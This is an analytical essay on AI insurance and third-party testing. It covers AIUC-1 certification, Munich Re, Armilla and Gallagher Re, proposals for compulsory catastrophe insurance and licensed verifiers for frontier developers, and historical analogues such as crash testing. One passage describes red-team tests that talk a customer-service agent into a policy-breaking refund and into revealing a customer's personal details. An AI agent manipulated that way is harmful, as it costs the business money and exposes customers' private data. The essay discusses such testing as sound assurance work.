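Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They launched it in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. By September 2026 they had raised another $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*). At the launch, Insurance Journal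 reported that AIUC believed companies hesitate to use AI because they don't know which tools to trust or who will be responsible for a mistake.

### What AIUC-1 requires

In an interview with Fortune (2025), Kvist compared AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, to SOC 2, a security audit that American software companies show to their business customers. Companies that sell AI agents get AIUC-1 certification so that their customers' lawyers and security staff will approve the purchase.

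In July 2026 AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and the text of the standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The standard then had 51 requirements in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Tests that outsiders must run |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | None named |
| Security | 10 | Resistance to hostile inputs |
| Safety | 12 | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, and other risks specific to the agent |
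| Reliability | 4 | Invented facts, and misuse of the tools the agent can operate |
| Accountability | 15 | None named |
| Society | 2 | None named |

Most of the 51 requirements concern policies, safeguards and records. For example, a company must log what its agent does, have a plan for a data leak, and tell people when they are talking to a machine. Six call for outside testers, and five of those require tests at least every three months.

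Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers and is enthusiastic about AIUC, gives an example of the testing. A start-up sells a customer service agent that can edit support tickets, issue refunds and read old chats. The testers talk the agent into a refund that breaks the company's policy, copy its output with a flood of automated requests, and get it to reveal a customer's personal details. The start-up then requires a person to approve large refunds, limits the number of requests and strips personal details from the stored chats. The testers repeat the successful attacks until those attacks no longer work.

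According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AI also helps to run the roughly 5,000 tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check. Using AI makes so many tests affordable, but an AI grader may miss the kinds of mistake that the agent makes.

The two requirements under "society" cover the gravest harms, which are the use of AI for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As evidence, AIUC mainly looks for the results of tests that the developer of the underlying model ran itself. This is practical, because a start-up that builds a customer service agent on another company's model could hardly run such tests. But it means that AIUC relies on the developer's own work for the risks that most need an outside check.

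An outside auditor reviews each applicant's policies and records. The first such auditor was Schellman (2026), an American audit firm. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate. The initial audit usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. After that, AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the certified company renews its certificate every year.

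### A certified customer

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents. Businesses have deployed more than three million of its agents for work such as customer support and scheduling. The company said its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It did not name the insurers, give the policy limit or publish how many tests its agents failed.

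That is an average of about 417 tests for each category. If an agent passed all 417 tests in one category, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.7 per cent, by the common statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of tests. At that rate, if people tried that kind of trick 10,000 times a year, about 70 attempts could succeed. An insurer can accept that if each success costs a small refund, but not if one could cost tens of millions of dollars.

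The failure rate alone is not enough to set a premium either. If *N* is the number of conversations in a year, *a* the share in which someone tries the trick, *f* the failure rate and *c* the average cost of a failure, then

expected yearly loss = *N* × *a* × *f* × *c*.

If there are 10 million conversations, one in every 1,000 includes an attempt, the AI fails in 0.7 per cent of those attempts, and each failure leads to a $300 refund, the expected loss is $21,000. All of these inputs except the failure rate are invented. AIUC's tests measure only the failure rate, *f*. An insurer has to get the other three figures from the customer's logs and from past claims, and AI insurers have few past claims.

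AIUC says it models its tests on real failures, which helps, but a tester who deliberately attacks an agent will find more faults than ordinary callers do. The results are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tests than for predicting what either will cost.

A certificate covers only a specific agent set up in a specific way. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate does not show that a bank has set up the product safely. If a bank gives a certified voice agent access to customers' accounts, it creates a risk that the original tests may not have covered. ElevenLabs offers its customers a shorter route to their own certificates, and says that one customer, whose agent answers property inquiries, finished in four weeks.

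### Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo

The reinsurer Munich Re sells a narrower kind of cover called aiSure. An AI supplier guarantees that its system will reach a certain accuracy, and the insurance pays if it doesn't. According to The Royal Gazette, the supplier and its customer agree on the target in advance, and it varies by system.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier promises a bank that its software will catch 95 per cent of fraudulent payments. The bank faces $100 million of attempted fraud in a year, and the software catches 92 per cent. The supplier owes the bank the missing 3 per cent, or $3 million, and the insurance repays the supplier. Nobody has to prove that anyone was careless, but the parties must agree on how to measure the fraud the software missed.

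Munich Re examines an AI system before it offers cover. In one of its examples, a bank wants to use its own AI models to value houses for mortgages, a job that professional valuers used to do. Munich Re reviews the models and then pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists other uses, including software that finds faults in solar panels or stops credit card fraud. Munich Re also worked with the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS on CertAI, a service that checked whether AI systems were robust, fair and secure.

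This resembles the business of Hartford Steam Boiler, which Munich Re now owns, in that the company inspecting the system also has its own money at risk. The method suits tasks with a right answer that someone can check later. It would be much harder to agree on an accuracy target for an agent that negotiates contracts or runs a company's computer systems.

Armilla, another specialist, sells liability insurance for mistakes that AI systems make. Chaucer, the Lloyd's of London insurer that leads the group behind the policy, says the policy covers invented answers, performance that declines over time, and the cost of defending lawsuits over either. Armilla is a "coverholder", a firm that Lloyd's insurers allow to sell policies on their behalf. Armilla assesses the AI system and decides whether to insure it, while the Lloyd's insurers carry the risk, according to agentinsured-eu's *Armilla and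 the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*.

Armilla and Chaucer also sell a combined product, described in Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. Chaucer's policy covers hacking, ransomware and system failures, and Armilla's covers liability when the AI itself goes wrong. Rules written in advance determine which policy applies. Such rules could reduce gaps like the one that left the French supermarkets without cover for their spoiled food.

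| Insurer | What it covers | Highest limit | Who examines the system | Who backs the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Harm from certified agents, such as false answers, data leaks and wrong refunds | $50m | AIUC, with an outside auditor | Partner insurers, including some at Lloyd's |
| Munich Re's aiSure, sold through Mosaic | A system that misses an agreed accuracy target | €15m | Munich Re | Munich Re and Mosaic |
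| Armilla | Liability for AI mistakes | $25m or more | Armilla | Chaucer and other Lloyd's insurers |
| Testudo | Liability for AI mistakes | $9.25m | Unclear | Atrium and QBE |

Mosaic, a specialist insurer, sells the cover and decides whom to insure, while Munich Re supplies the technical assessment (Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*). The information about Testudo's limit and backers is less certain than the rest because it comes from agentinsured-eu, a minor website about AI insurance.

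These limits are small next to the losses AIUC cites to sell its insurance. According to Neely, the company's premise is that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, four times AIUC's highest limit.

### Does the tester lose money if the test is wrong?

An independent tester neither makes the product nor depends on the maker's approval. AIUC doesn't make the agents it certifies, but it depends on the companies that do, because they choose it, pay for the audit and the insurance together, and can use another provider or go without.

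Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises several objections in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, whereas accountants' and standards bodies oversee comparable certificates. Customers choose among the accredited auditors, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Under AIUC-1, customers also decide what counts as an agent and which one to certify. Zeltser adds that some safety and society requirements involve so much judgment that a company can meet them with documents alone.

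Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged loans into securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the ratings turned out to be much too high.

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified a dangerous agent. A rating agency collected its fee whether or not a bond defaulted, but a tester that also sells the insurance loses money on claims. *Why You Should Join* makes the same point, which is the best argument for combining testing with insurance.

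The newsletter also explains how AIUC earns its money, which weakens the argument. A partner insurer issues the policy, collects the premium and pays the claims. AIUC receives a commission on the premium, and may receive a second one if claims stay low enough. Suppose a customer pays a hypothetical $200,000 premium. AIUC earns a 15 per cent commission of $30,000 and could earn a second commission of $10,000. If the tests miss a fault that leads to a $10 million claim, the partner insurer pays the $10 million and AIUC loses the second commission.

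AIUC would eventually lose more than that, because its partners might stop backing its policies and customers might stop trusting its certificate. Underwriters Laboratories had the same reason to protect its reputation, but the threat of a damaged reputation is a slower and weaker pressure than owing the claim. The founders' reply applies more strongly to Munich Re, which has its own capital at stake. It applies less well to Armilla if, like other coverholders, it earns a commission while Lloyd's insurers pay the claims.

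AIUC also advises the companies it certifies, which the early Underwriters Laboratories refused to do. According to Schellman, AIUC's staff help applicants find and fix gaps before the audit. This help probably makes applicants' agents safer, but AIUC then certifies work it helped to do and has little reason to decide that its help was not enough.

The public also learns less from AIUC than from Underwriters Laboratories' lists or the car insurers' crash ratings. An AIUC customer gets a certificate and a report, and decides who sees them. A company whose agent fails doesn't have to disclose it. AIUC does publish the text of the standard, which anyone can use for free, so part of its work is a public good.

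AIUC discloses that it has a commercial interest in outside checks of AI. It also told the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few testers or a few methods could create "correlated false confidence". If most large companies came to accept AIUC-1, a blind spot in its tests would affect every agent certified under it.

Certified customers will probably have fewer accidents than uncertified ones, but, as with the Factory Mutuals, some of the difference will be because careful companies are more likely to apply. AIUC could help show how much its certificate adds by publishing, without naming anyone, how many agents fail on their first attempt and how the results change after repairs. That would be better evidence than claims records are likely to provide for years.

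### Gallagher Re's complaint about present tests

Insurers that don't run their own tests have to use tests that others designed for different purposes. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued in its report *Anthropic's Fourth Way* that current methods of evaluating AI models are not fit for underwriting. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

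An underwriter needs to know how a model fails, but a benchmark measures only what it can do. Even if two models each answer 95 per cent of tax questions correctly, one might make scattered errors while the other always misreads the same rule. The second kind of fault could ruin an insurer because it could lead to claims from many policyholders at once.

Gallagher Re wants tests that use real inputs, include deliberate attacks and continue as developers update their models. It wants them to show how often a model invents facts, whether it decides the same case the same way twice, how it fails, and whether many users' systems could fail at the same time. Global Reinsurance reports that Gallagher Re sees firms that compare AI models, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, moving towards better tests.

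It also complains about models that developers release only to selected users, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model. Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Insurers would then charge for their uncertainty about the model as well as for the risk.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to cost its insurer $1 million or $9 million a year, and the insurer can't tell which. It has to charge at least $5 million. A developer that knows its model is the safe one would pay five times the expected loss, and may not buy. A reliable test would save that developer up to $4 million a year, so it has a good reason to pay for one itself. A developer with the dangerous model has just as good a reason to avoid testing, so the insurer could refuse to cover anyone who won't be tested.

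This explains why customers so often pay for AI tests, which is fine when only the customer benefits. But it does not explain who would pay to test a model that thousands of other companies use, because those companies and their insurers would all benefit without paying.

Outsiders can sometimes test a restricted model. According to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the same cyber attack tests on the restricted model Mythos and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they performed about equally well. Gallagher Re itself cites this result. But the tests measured the models' ability to attack computers, so an insurer can learn little from them about how often Mythos would make a costly mistake in an ordinary office.

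Gallagher Re earns money by arranging reinsurance, so it has an interest in the growth of this market. It wrote an earlier paper on AI insurance with Testudo and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Reinsurance News' *Gallagher Re report warns traditional insurance is failing to cover AI-related liabilities*. Some people in the industry regard warnings about uninsured AI risk as part of a campaign to sell new policies (PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026)). But an insurer with no wish to sell AI cover would have the same trouble with benchmarks.

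### How much money premiums could provide

The consultancy Deloitte forecasts that AI insurance premiums could reach as much as $4.8 billion a year by 2032. Why You Should Join quotes an estimate of $4.7 billion, which is probably the same forecast. American car insurers spend about one cent of every $100 of premium on the institute that runs their crash tests. At that rate, AI insurers would spend about $520,000 on shared testing in 2032.

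That is less than a third of the $1.8 million a year it would take to employ six experienced evaluators, assuming each costs $300,000 in pay and overheads. SOC 2 audits, to which Kvist compares his own, cost between $20,000 and $60,000 each, so the money would pay for between nine and 26. AIUC's September funding round alone would cover this annual amount for 77 years.

The car insurers' rate is low partly because their market is enormous, so it may be the wrong rate to use. Swiss building insurers provide two other rates, though their prevention spending includes fire brigades as well as research.

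| Rate taken from | Share of premiums | Yearly amount on $4.8bn |
|---|---|---|
| American car insurers, for their crash-testing institute | 0.011% | $0.5m |
| Private Swiss building insurers, beyond what the law requires | about 0.9% | $44m |
| Public Swiss monopolies, all prevention | about 22% | $1,050m |

The middle rate would pay for a body somewhat larger than the car insurers' institute, which spent $34.1 million in 2023. To match that budget, AI insurers would have to contribute 71 cents per $100 of premium, about twice the rate American cyber insurers would need to raise the same sum. AI insurers could afford this. If half of premiums went on claims, testing would cover their combined contribution for a year by cutting that year's claims by about 1.4 per cent. But cyber insurers never set up a laboratory, even though their worldwide market is already more than three times the size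 Deloitte forecasts for AI insurance.

AI insurers may still spend far more than this on tests of their own customers, as boiler insurers do on inspections. An insurer that spent 5 per cent of $4.8 billion that way would spend $240 million a year. The tests would benefit its customers and the people their agents deal with. Rival insurers would learn nothing from the results unless the insurer published them.

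### Who pays to examine the frontier developers

All these agents run on models from a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI. In late 2026, these developers themselves arrange most of the outside scrutiny they receive. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff nearly the same access as employees. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

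On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors hired by developers have the same problem as those hired by AIUC customers, because the company being audited chooses and pays them. A legal requirement only prevents developers from going without an auditor.

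Insurers do not appear to take part in these arrangements, and they have good reasons to let others pay. If METR publishes what it finds at Anthropic, any insurer can read it for free. AIUC already uses developers' own test results for its two requirements on catastrophic misuse. An insurer that paid for a second examination would benefit only from the new information it produced.

Insurer-funded testing could add something, because evaluators such as METR mostly study what a model is capable of and whether it stays under control. They are less likely to measure how often it gives a bookkeeper a wrong figure. Suppose six evaluators measured that for $1.8 million, and their work cut AI insurance claims by 1 per cent for a year. If the market reached the size Deloitte forecasts for 2032 and half of premiums went on claims, an insurer that funded the work would need 7.5 per cent of the market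 to break even. In a market a tenth of that size, it would need 75 per cent.

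## Proposals to make AI developers insure against catastrophe

Specialist insurers now sell AI policies that pay up to about $50 million. If an AI system helped someone shut down a power grid or release a dangerous virus, the damage could be a thousand times larger, and no insurer sells cover on that scale to the developers of the most capable models. Several authors want governments to make developers buy such cover. Trout, who has worked out the idea in most detail, cares less about compensating victims than about giving insurers with billions of dollars at risk a reason to inspect developers and pay for safety research.

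### Why developers may take too little care

Trout's usual example of a careless firm is one that could not pay for the harm it might do. In his 2025 article, he tested whether AI developers fit this description by comparing their finances with a $20 billion bill, roughly the most he thinks insurers could cover for any one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but smaller start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have had to raise more money from investors just after a disaster, though both companies have grown since.

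Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets were the lesser problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That guess depends on the size of the bill. Trout and colleagues put the health losses from Covid-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion, which is more than 500 times as much and more than any developer could pay.

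Trout puts more weight on competition for customers. Developers already spend money on safety that customers notice, because a company whose model stops inventing facts will win business. A precaution against a rare disaster wins hardly any, and the same money could make the next model more capable. As evidence, Trout cites press reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release. He adds that OpenAI closed its team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent said safety research should be a higher priority. Press reports and opinions do not measure how far spending falls short, and developers have let in more outside evaluators since Trout wrote.

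Rivals can also copy safety research, which is mostly ideas, so each developer gains by letting another pay for it. Developers share a reputation too. After the Three Mile Island accident, owners of American nuclear plants realised that they were "hostages of each other", because one owner's mistake could turn the public against all of them. Likewise, when an AI developer cuts corners, its competitors bear most of the damage to the industry's reputation.

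### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two laws that would make companies buy insurance.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers, and many businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most capable models |
| Harms | A wide range, including small, frequent ones | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
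| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
| Captives | A developer may use its own | Not accepted, and the insurer needs a high rating for financial strength |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Several insurers would compete for the business, sell cover cheaply to gain customers and learn about the risk only as claims came in. Their attention would be spread over many small policies, so they would spend little on each customer's safety. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own.

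Trout doubts that a $100 million limit would change much, even if the law required insurers to cover catastrophes. One person in the industry told him that insurers might at best form a working group on the subject, and at worst add it to the duties of someone already busy.

The narrow mandate would concentrate billions of dollars of risk on a handful of customers, so an insurer could not wait to learn about the danger from claims. It would have to study how each developer might cause a disaster, and then require precautions. Trout also wants the law to make developers liable for these catastrophes whether or not they were careless, so that their insurer could not save money by showing that they weren't negligent.

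### The price, and the gap in supply

Trout bases his estimates of price and capacity on conversations with insurers, because nobody sells such a policy. He expects cover of up to a few hundred million dollars to have a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same amount of cover. He thinks insurers would probably refuse to sell cover much above $500 million.

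AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) arrives at similar figures by another route. It proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of the money if a disaster that the contract defines takes place. The proposal assumes that AI would cost investors 2 per cent of the fund in an average year. For taking on a new and uncertain risk, they would want four to six times that amount on top, so the developer would pay

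2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10 to 14% of the fund each year.

If five developers each paid $10 million, together they would have $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2 per cent is a guess, and the multiple comes from bonds that cover mostly natural disasters. Investors might want more for AI, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also lower technology share prices. AI Frontiers suggests tying each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety, so that a company with poor audit results would pay more.

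Trout and colleagues agree that bonds could provide some of the money, but they note that bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also need somebody to assess the developer before pricing a bond, so bonds would not remove the need for testing.

A limit of $2 billion for each developer is at least four times what Trout thinks insurers would willingly sell. If a government passed only the narrow mandate, developers might find no insurer and have to stop work, which Trout does not want. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they failed to agree, it could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators set up when the ordinary market will not provide cover. Developers would have reason to prefer the mutual because the pool would charge them more.

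### How a shared insurer would come to pay for research

Under the narrow mandate, one insurer would probably cover the whole industry, and this matters for research. Suppose, using invented numbers, five developers each carry $2 billion of cover, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of causing an accident that uses up its policy. Each developer's expected loss is then $40 million a year. A research programme whose results all five can use costs $30 million.

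| Who pays for the research | Expected loss each year | Cut in the risk needed to recover $30m in one year | Cut needed if the benefit lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer acting alone | $40m | 75% | 15% |
| An insurer that covers all five | $200m | 15% | 3% |

If the mutual paid, the programme would cost each member $6 million, and every member would have to pay its share. The saving would also last longer than in an ordinary insurance market, because no rival insurer could use the research to undercut the mutual's prices. Avraham and Porat fear that customers will drop their cover once they become safer, but the law would still require developers to keep theirs. In a forced pool, the saving would go to the insurance companies instead of the developers, at least until premiums fell. Trout also expects such a pool to spend less on prevention than a mutual would.

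Trout thinks the research would help insurers judge and control the models their customers already sell. He suggests tests for dangerous abilities and methods for controlling agents that nobody fully trusts. He does not expect an insurer to fund entirely new ways of building AI. Developers could lend the mutual some of their engineers, as nuclear companies do, which would give it expertise that insurers and governments mostly lack.

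The policy limit also restricts which precautions the insurer would pay for. A precaution that cut a disaster's damage from $200 billion to $20 billion would greatly benefit the public, but it would save an insurer with a $2 billion limit nothing.

A shared insurer also might not tell the public what it found. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose both companies' failings. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. Trout uses the case to show that the owners came to police one another, but it also shows that a group with a shared reputation has a reason to keep bad news quiet. The nuclear industry's own inspection body did sometimes use disclosure against a careless member. It once passed damaging information to the federal regulator, which led to the removal of two senior executives at a plant owner.

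### The shipowners' clubs

In 1855, shipowners began forming clubs to insure one another against large claims. A British law of the previous year had made them liable for more kinds of injury and damage, and marine insurers did not want the risk. Twelve such clubs now cover more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026). The clubs share any claim above $10 million. Together they buy reinsurance that pays up to $3.1 billion for a single claim, and behind that they have promised one another enough to pay about $9 billion.

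The clubs arrange ship inspections and crew training, and can refuse to cover an owner who ignores their rules. Refusal is a severe penalty, because a tanker without this insurance cannot dock at almost all major oil ports. CSIS gives an example from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off most tankers carrying Iranian oil from the insurance. Shipowners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

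The clubs show that a mutual can offer cover in the billions, but they spread their claims over most of the world's ships, and one collision does not make another more likely. In a mutual of five AI developers, a $2 billion claim would require $400 million from each. Trout accepts that pooling works badly for such rare and enormous losses. He defends the mutual because its members, with so much to lose, would work hard to prevent an accident.

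Afroze proposes pools with more members and smaller claims, one each for AI in finance, health care and employment. Each pool would include the companies that build the systems and the businesses that use them. Membership would be compulsory above a certain scale, such as for employers that used AI to make more than 10,000 hiring decisions a year. The pools could share test environments and audit methods that a small business could not afford. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from any member that had broken its rules.

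Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. This could work well for an error by one company but would work less well if a fault in one widely used model caused claims in finance, health care and employment, because all the pools would need help at the same time.

### A public backstop

Trout and colleagues think that private money could just about cover a disaster in the low tens of billions of dollars, and that only governments could pay for anything much larger. Their July 2026 blueprint sketches layers of cover for developers, in proportions they describe as illustrative. As CSIS summarises it, insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, with the government as a backstop for both.

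Trout and colleagues want the government to promise, before a disaster, to cover catastrophic losses from AI. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged much more for it. Many bank loans required the cover, so builders had to halt large projects until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear that after an AI accident, insurers could similarly withdraw cover from businesses that had nothing to do with it.

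Trout and colleagues accept that a public promise to pay may make developers less careful, and cite evidence that the American terrorism programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has had this effect. They prefer the nuclear arrangement, in which reactor owners must pay a large share before Congress considers paying anything. They also argue that even without a promise, the government would come under pressure to rescue victims and important companies after any catastrophe. If it promised beforehand, it could demand premiums and safety measures in return. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether a model helps people to build weapons, which no private tester could run.

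CSIS recommends that Congress design the backstop now but wait for better data on AI incidents before setting its size. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. That is true for taxpayers, but a developer that expected the government to pay might still take more risks in the years when nothing went wrong. Making the industry pay first would reduce that danger but not remove it.

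The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyber attack of 2017. They did not settle the dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, until January 2024.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants governments to require liability insurance from AI companies, as they do from nuclear plant operators. CSIS doubts that this approach would transfer so easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and an accident happens at one site. Businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, and a single fault could harm thousands of businesses in different industries. It would be hard to establish which losses came from the same event, or whether the developer, the business using the model or someone else should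 pay.

Trout's narrow mandate avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to a few developers, who are easier to find than their customers. He would also make the developer alone liable for the named catastrophes, as American law in effect does for the owner of a reactor. A victim would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm. Trout admits that this would be difficult if many AI agents from different companies contributed to a disaster.

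Courts could also charge developers for risks that no insurer will cover. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a co-author of the blueprint, wants larger punitive damages after a near miss. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, but the expected cost of the disaster was $1 billion. Adding that $1 billion as punitive damages would make the developer pay for the risk while it still had the money. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends something similar, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Other scholars would limit punitive damages instead, because insurers can more easily cover liabilities they can predict.

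### Licensed verifiers

American lawmakers have done more on AI inspection than on AI insurance. Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the idea of an independent verification organisation, a private body that a government licenses to check AI systems against safety standards. Fathom also paid for the CSIS report, which recommends the idea.

In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a trial starting in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and any whose system passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues them. A bill in Ohio would go further by making courts presume that a verified company was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had checked for. To overcome this presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had misbehaved intentionally, misled the verifier or hidden a danger.

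Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months. The verifier would report weaknesses in a developer's safety controls, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. None of the laws and bills that CSIS describes would require developers to buy insurance.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and like Zeltser he compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas a state could license verifiers. The Connecticut and Ohio measures also bar a verifier's staff from working for the companies they check or owning shares in them. An insurer that relied on a verifier's report would still risk its own money, so it would have a reason to notice if the verifier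 was too lenient.

These rules would help, although a verifier would still depend on developers for its income. Ohio's presumption could also weaken the insurer's incentive to improve safety. If verified developers seldom lost in court, their insurer would pay fewer claims whether or not accidents became rarer, and would gain less from preventing them. Connecticut's milder rule preserves more of that incentive.

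### Objections to compulsory insurance

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on. Based on the history of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff also expect insurers to struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones. Trout replies in a January 2026 article that every new risk starts without claims, and that testers can attack a live AI system far more cheaply than they could stress-test a reactor. He adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000, and that the insurers were roughly right. But a reactor changes little over decades, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year.

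As a fallback, Trout argues that even a crude premium would help. If premiums rose with the number of people using a model, a developer would pay more as it expanded, which might slow the race. He concedes that such a premium would not reward a developer for taking more care. An insurer would have to encourage care by other means, such as refusing cover until the developer adopted a particular safeguard.

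Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not thought about, such as large terrorist attacks (before 2001) and long business closures in a pandemic. A law that named the catastrophes to be insured would at least make insurers study them, and Trout suggests also requiring regular searches for new threats.

Insurers might also lobby against wider liability for their customers, because it would raise their costs. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that American courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured. He also cites a study of the laws that limited injury claims in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. But that study covered ordinary insurers, and a mutual of AI developers would represent some of the richest companies in the world. These companies could lobby without a mutual, but a mutual would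 give them a permanent organisation with a shared interest in limiting liability.

Finally, governments might rely on insurers and neglect to build expertise of their own. Trout thinks private and public regulation can strengthen each other, since the threat of government action keeps private inspectors strict and lawmakers can adopt rules that insurers have already tried. He acknowledges that the question needs its own paper. But officials' reliance on cyber insurers may have delayed compulsory reporting of attacks. A government that made AI developers buy insurance could avoid a similar delay by requiring them to report serious incidents to a public body from the start.

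## Whose risks insurers put first

A law that made AI developers buy insurance could also name the harms that insurers had to cover. Without such a law, insurers choose for themselves, and the way they earn money suggests they will work hardest on losses that their policies cover, that come soon, and for which a court can hold somebody responsible. They will probably also care as much about reducing the cost of a claim as about preventing the injury behind it. Older kinds of insurance can be used to check these predictions, though each provides some evidence against them.

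### Bumpers

IIHS, the car insurers' crash-testing institute, became a research organisation in 1969 and began testing bumpers that year, 26 years before it published its first crash ratings. It ran cars into a flat barrier at 5 miles per hour, according to Automotive Fleet's *Insurance Institute Assesses Bumper Damage in Crash Tests*. The results led to the first federal bumper rules, which required bumpers to resist damage at up to 5 miles per hour. The Reagan administration rolled the rules back in 1982.

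People are seldom badly hurt at that speed. When IIHS tested the bumpers of midsize cars in 2007, it did not assess passenger safety, and General Motors said the tests were "really not an occupant safety issue", according to Insurance Journal's *Study* (2007). The tests in IIHS's *Bumper Test and Rating Protocol* (2010) were gentler than some parking accidents. Cars hit a barrier shaped like another car's bumper at 10 kilometres per hour with the full front or rear, and at 5 kilometres per hour with a corner.

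Insurers had a lot of money at stake, however. Automotive Fleet reported that claims of $4,500 or less for damage in common front and rear impacts came to more than $6 billion a year. A 1 per cent cut from better bumpers would have saved insurers $60 million a year, well above the institute's entire 2023 budget. Bumpers had plenty of room to improve, since they kept damage away from expensive parts such as headlights in only two of 68 tests.

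The institute began with a loss that its members' policies covered, as the theory predicts, but its best-known ratings today aim to prevent deaths. One explanation is that William Haddon, the physician who ran the institute from 1969 to 1985, set its research agenda with public health in mind. The institute also costs insurers so little that they have no strong reason to insist that every test pay for itself.

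### Asbestos

The fire insurers' laboratory in Chicago, which later became Underwriters Laboratories, issued its first official report on 24 March 1894. Its subject was an asbestos paper that the maker claimed was fireproof and did not absorb moisture. William Merrill, who founded the laboratory, agreed that the paper was fireproof but found that it "cannot be considered a non-absorptive or an insulating material". The product therefore failed, but Merrill had confirmed the property that made builders want asbestos.

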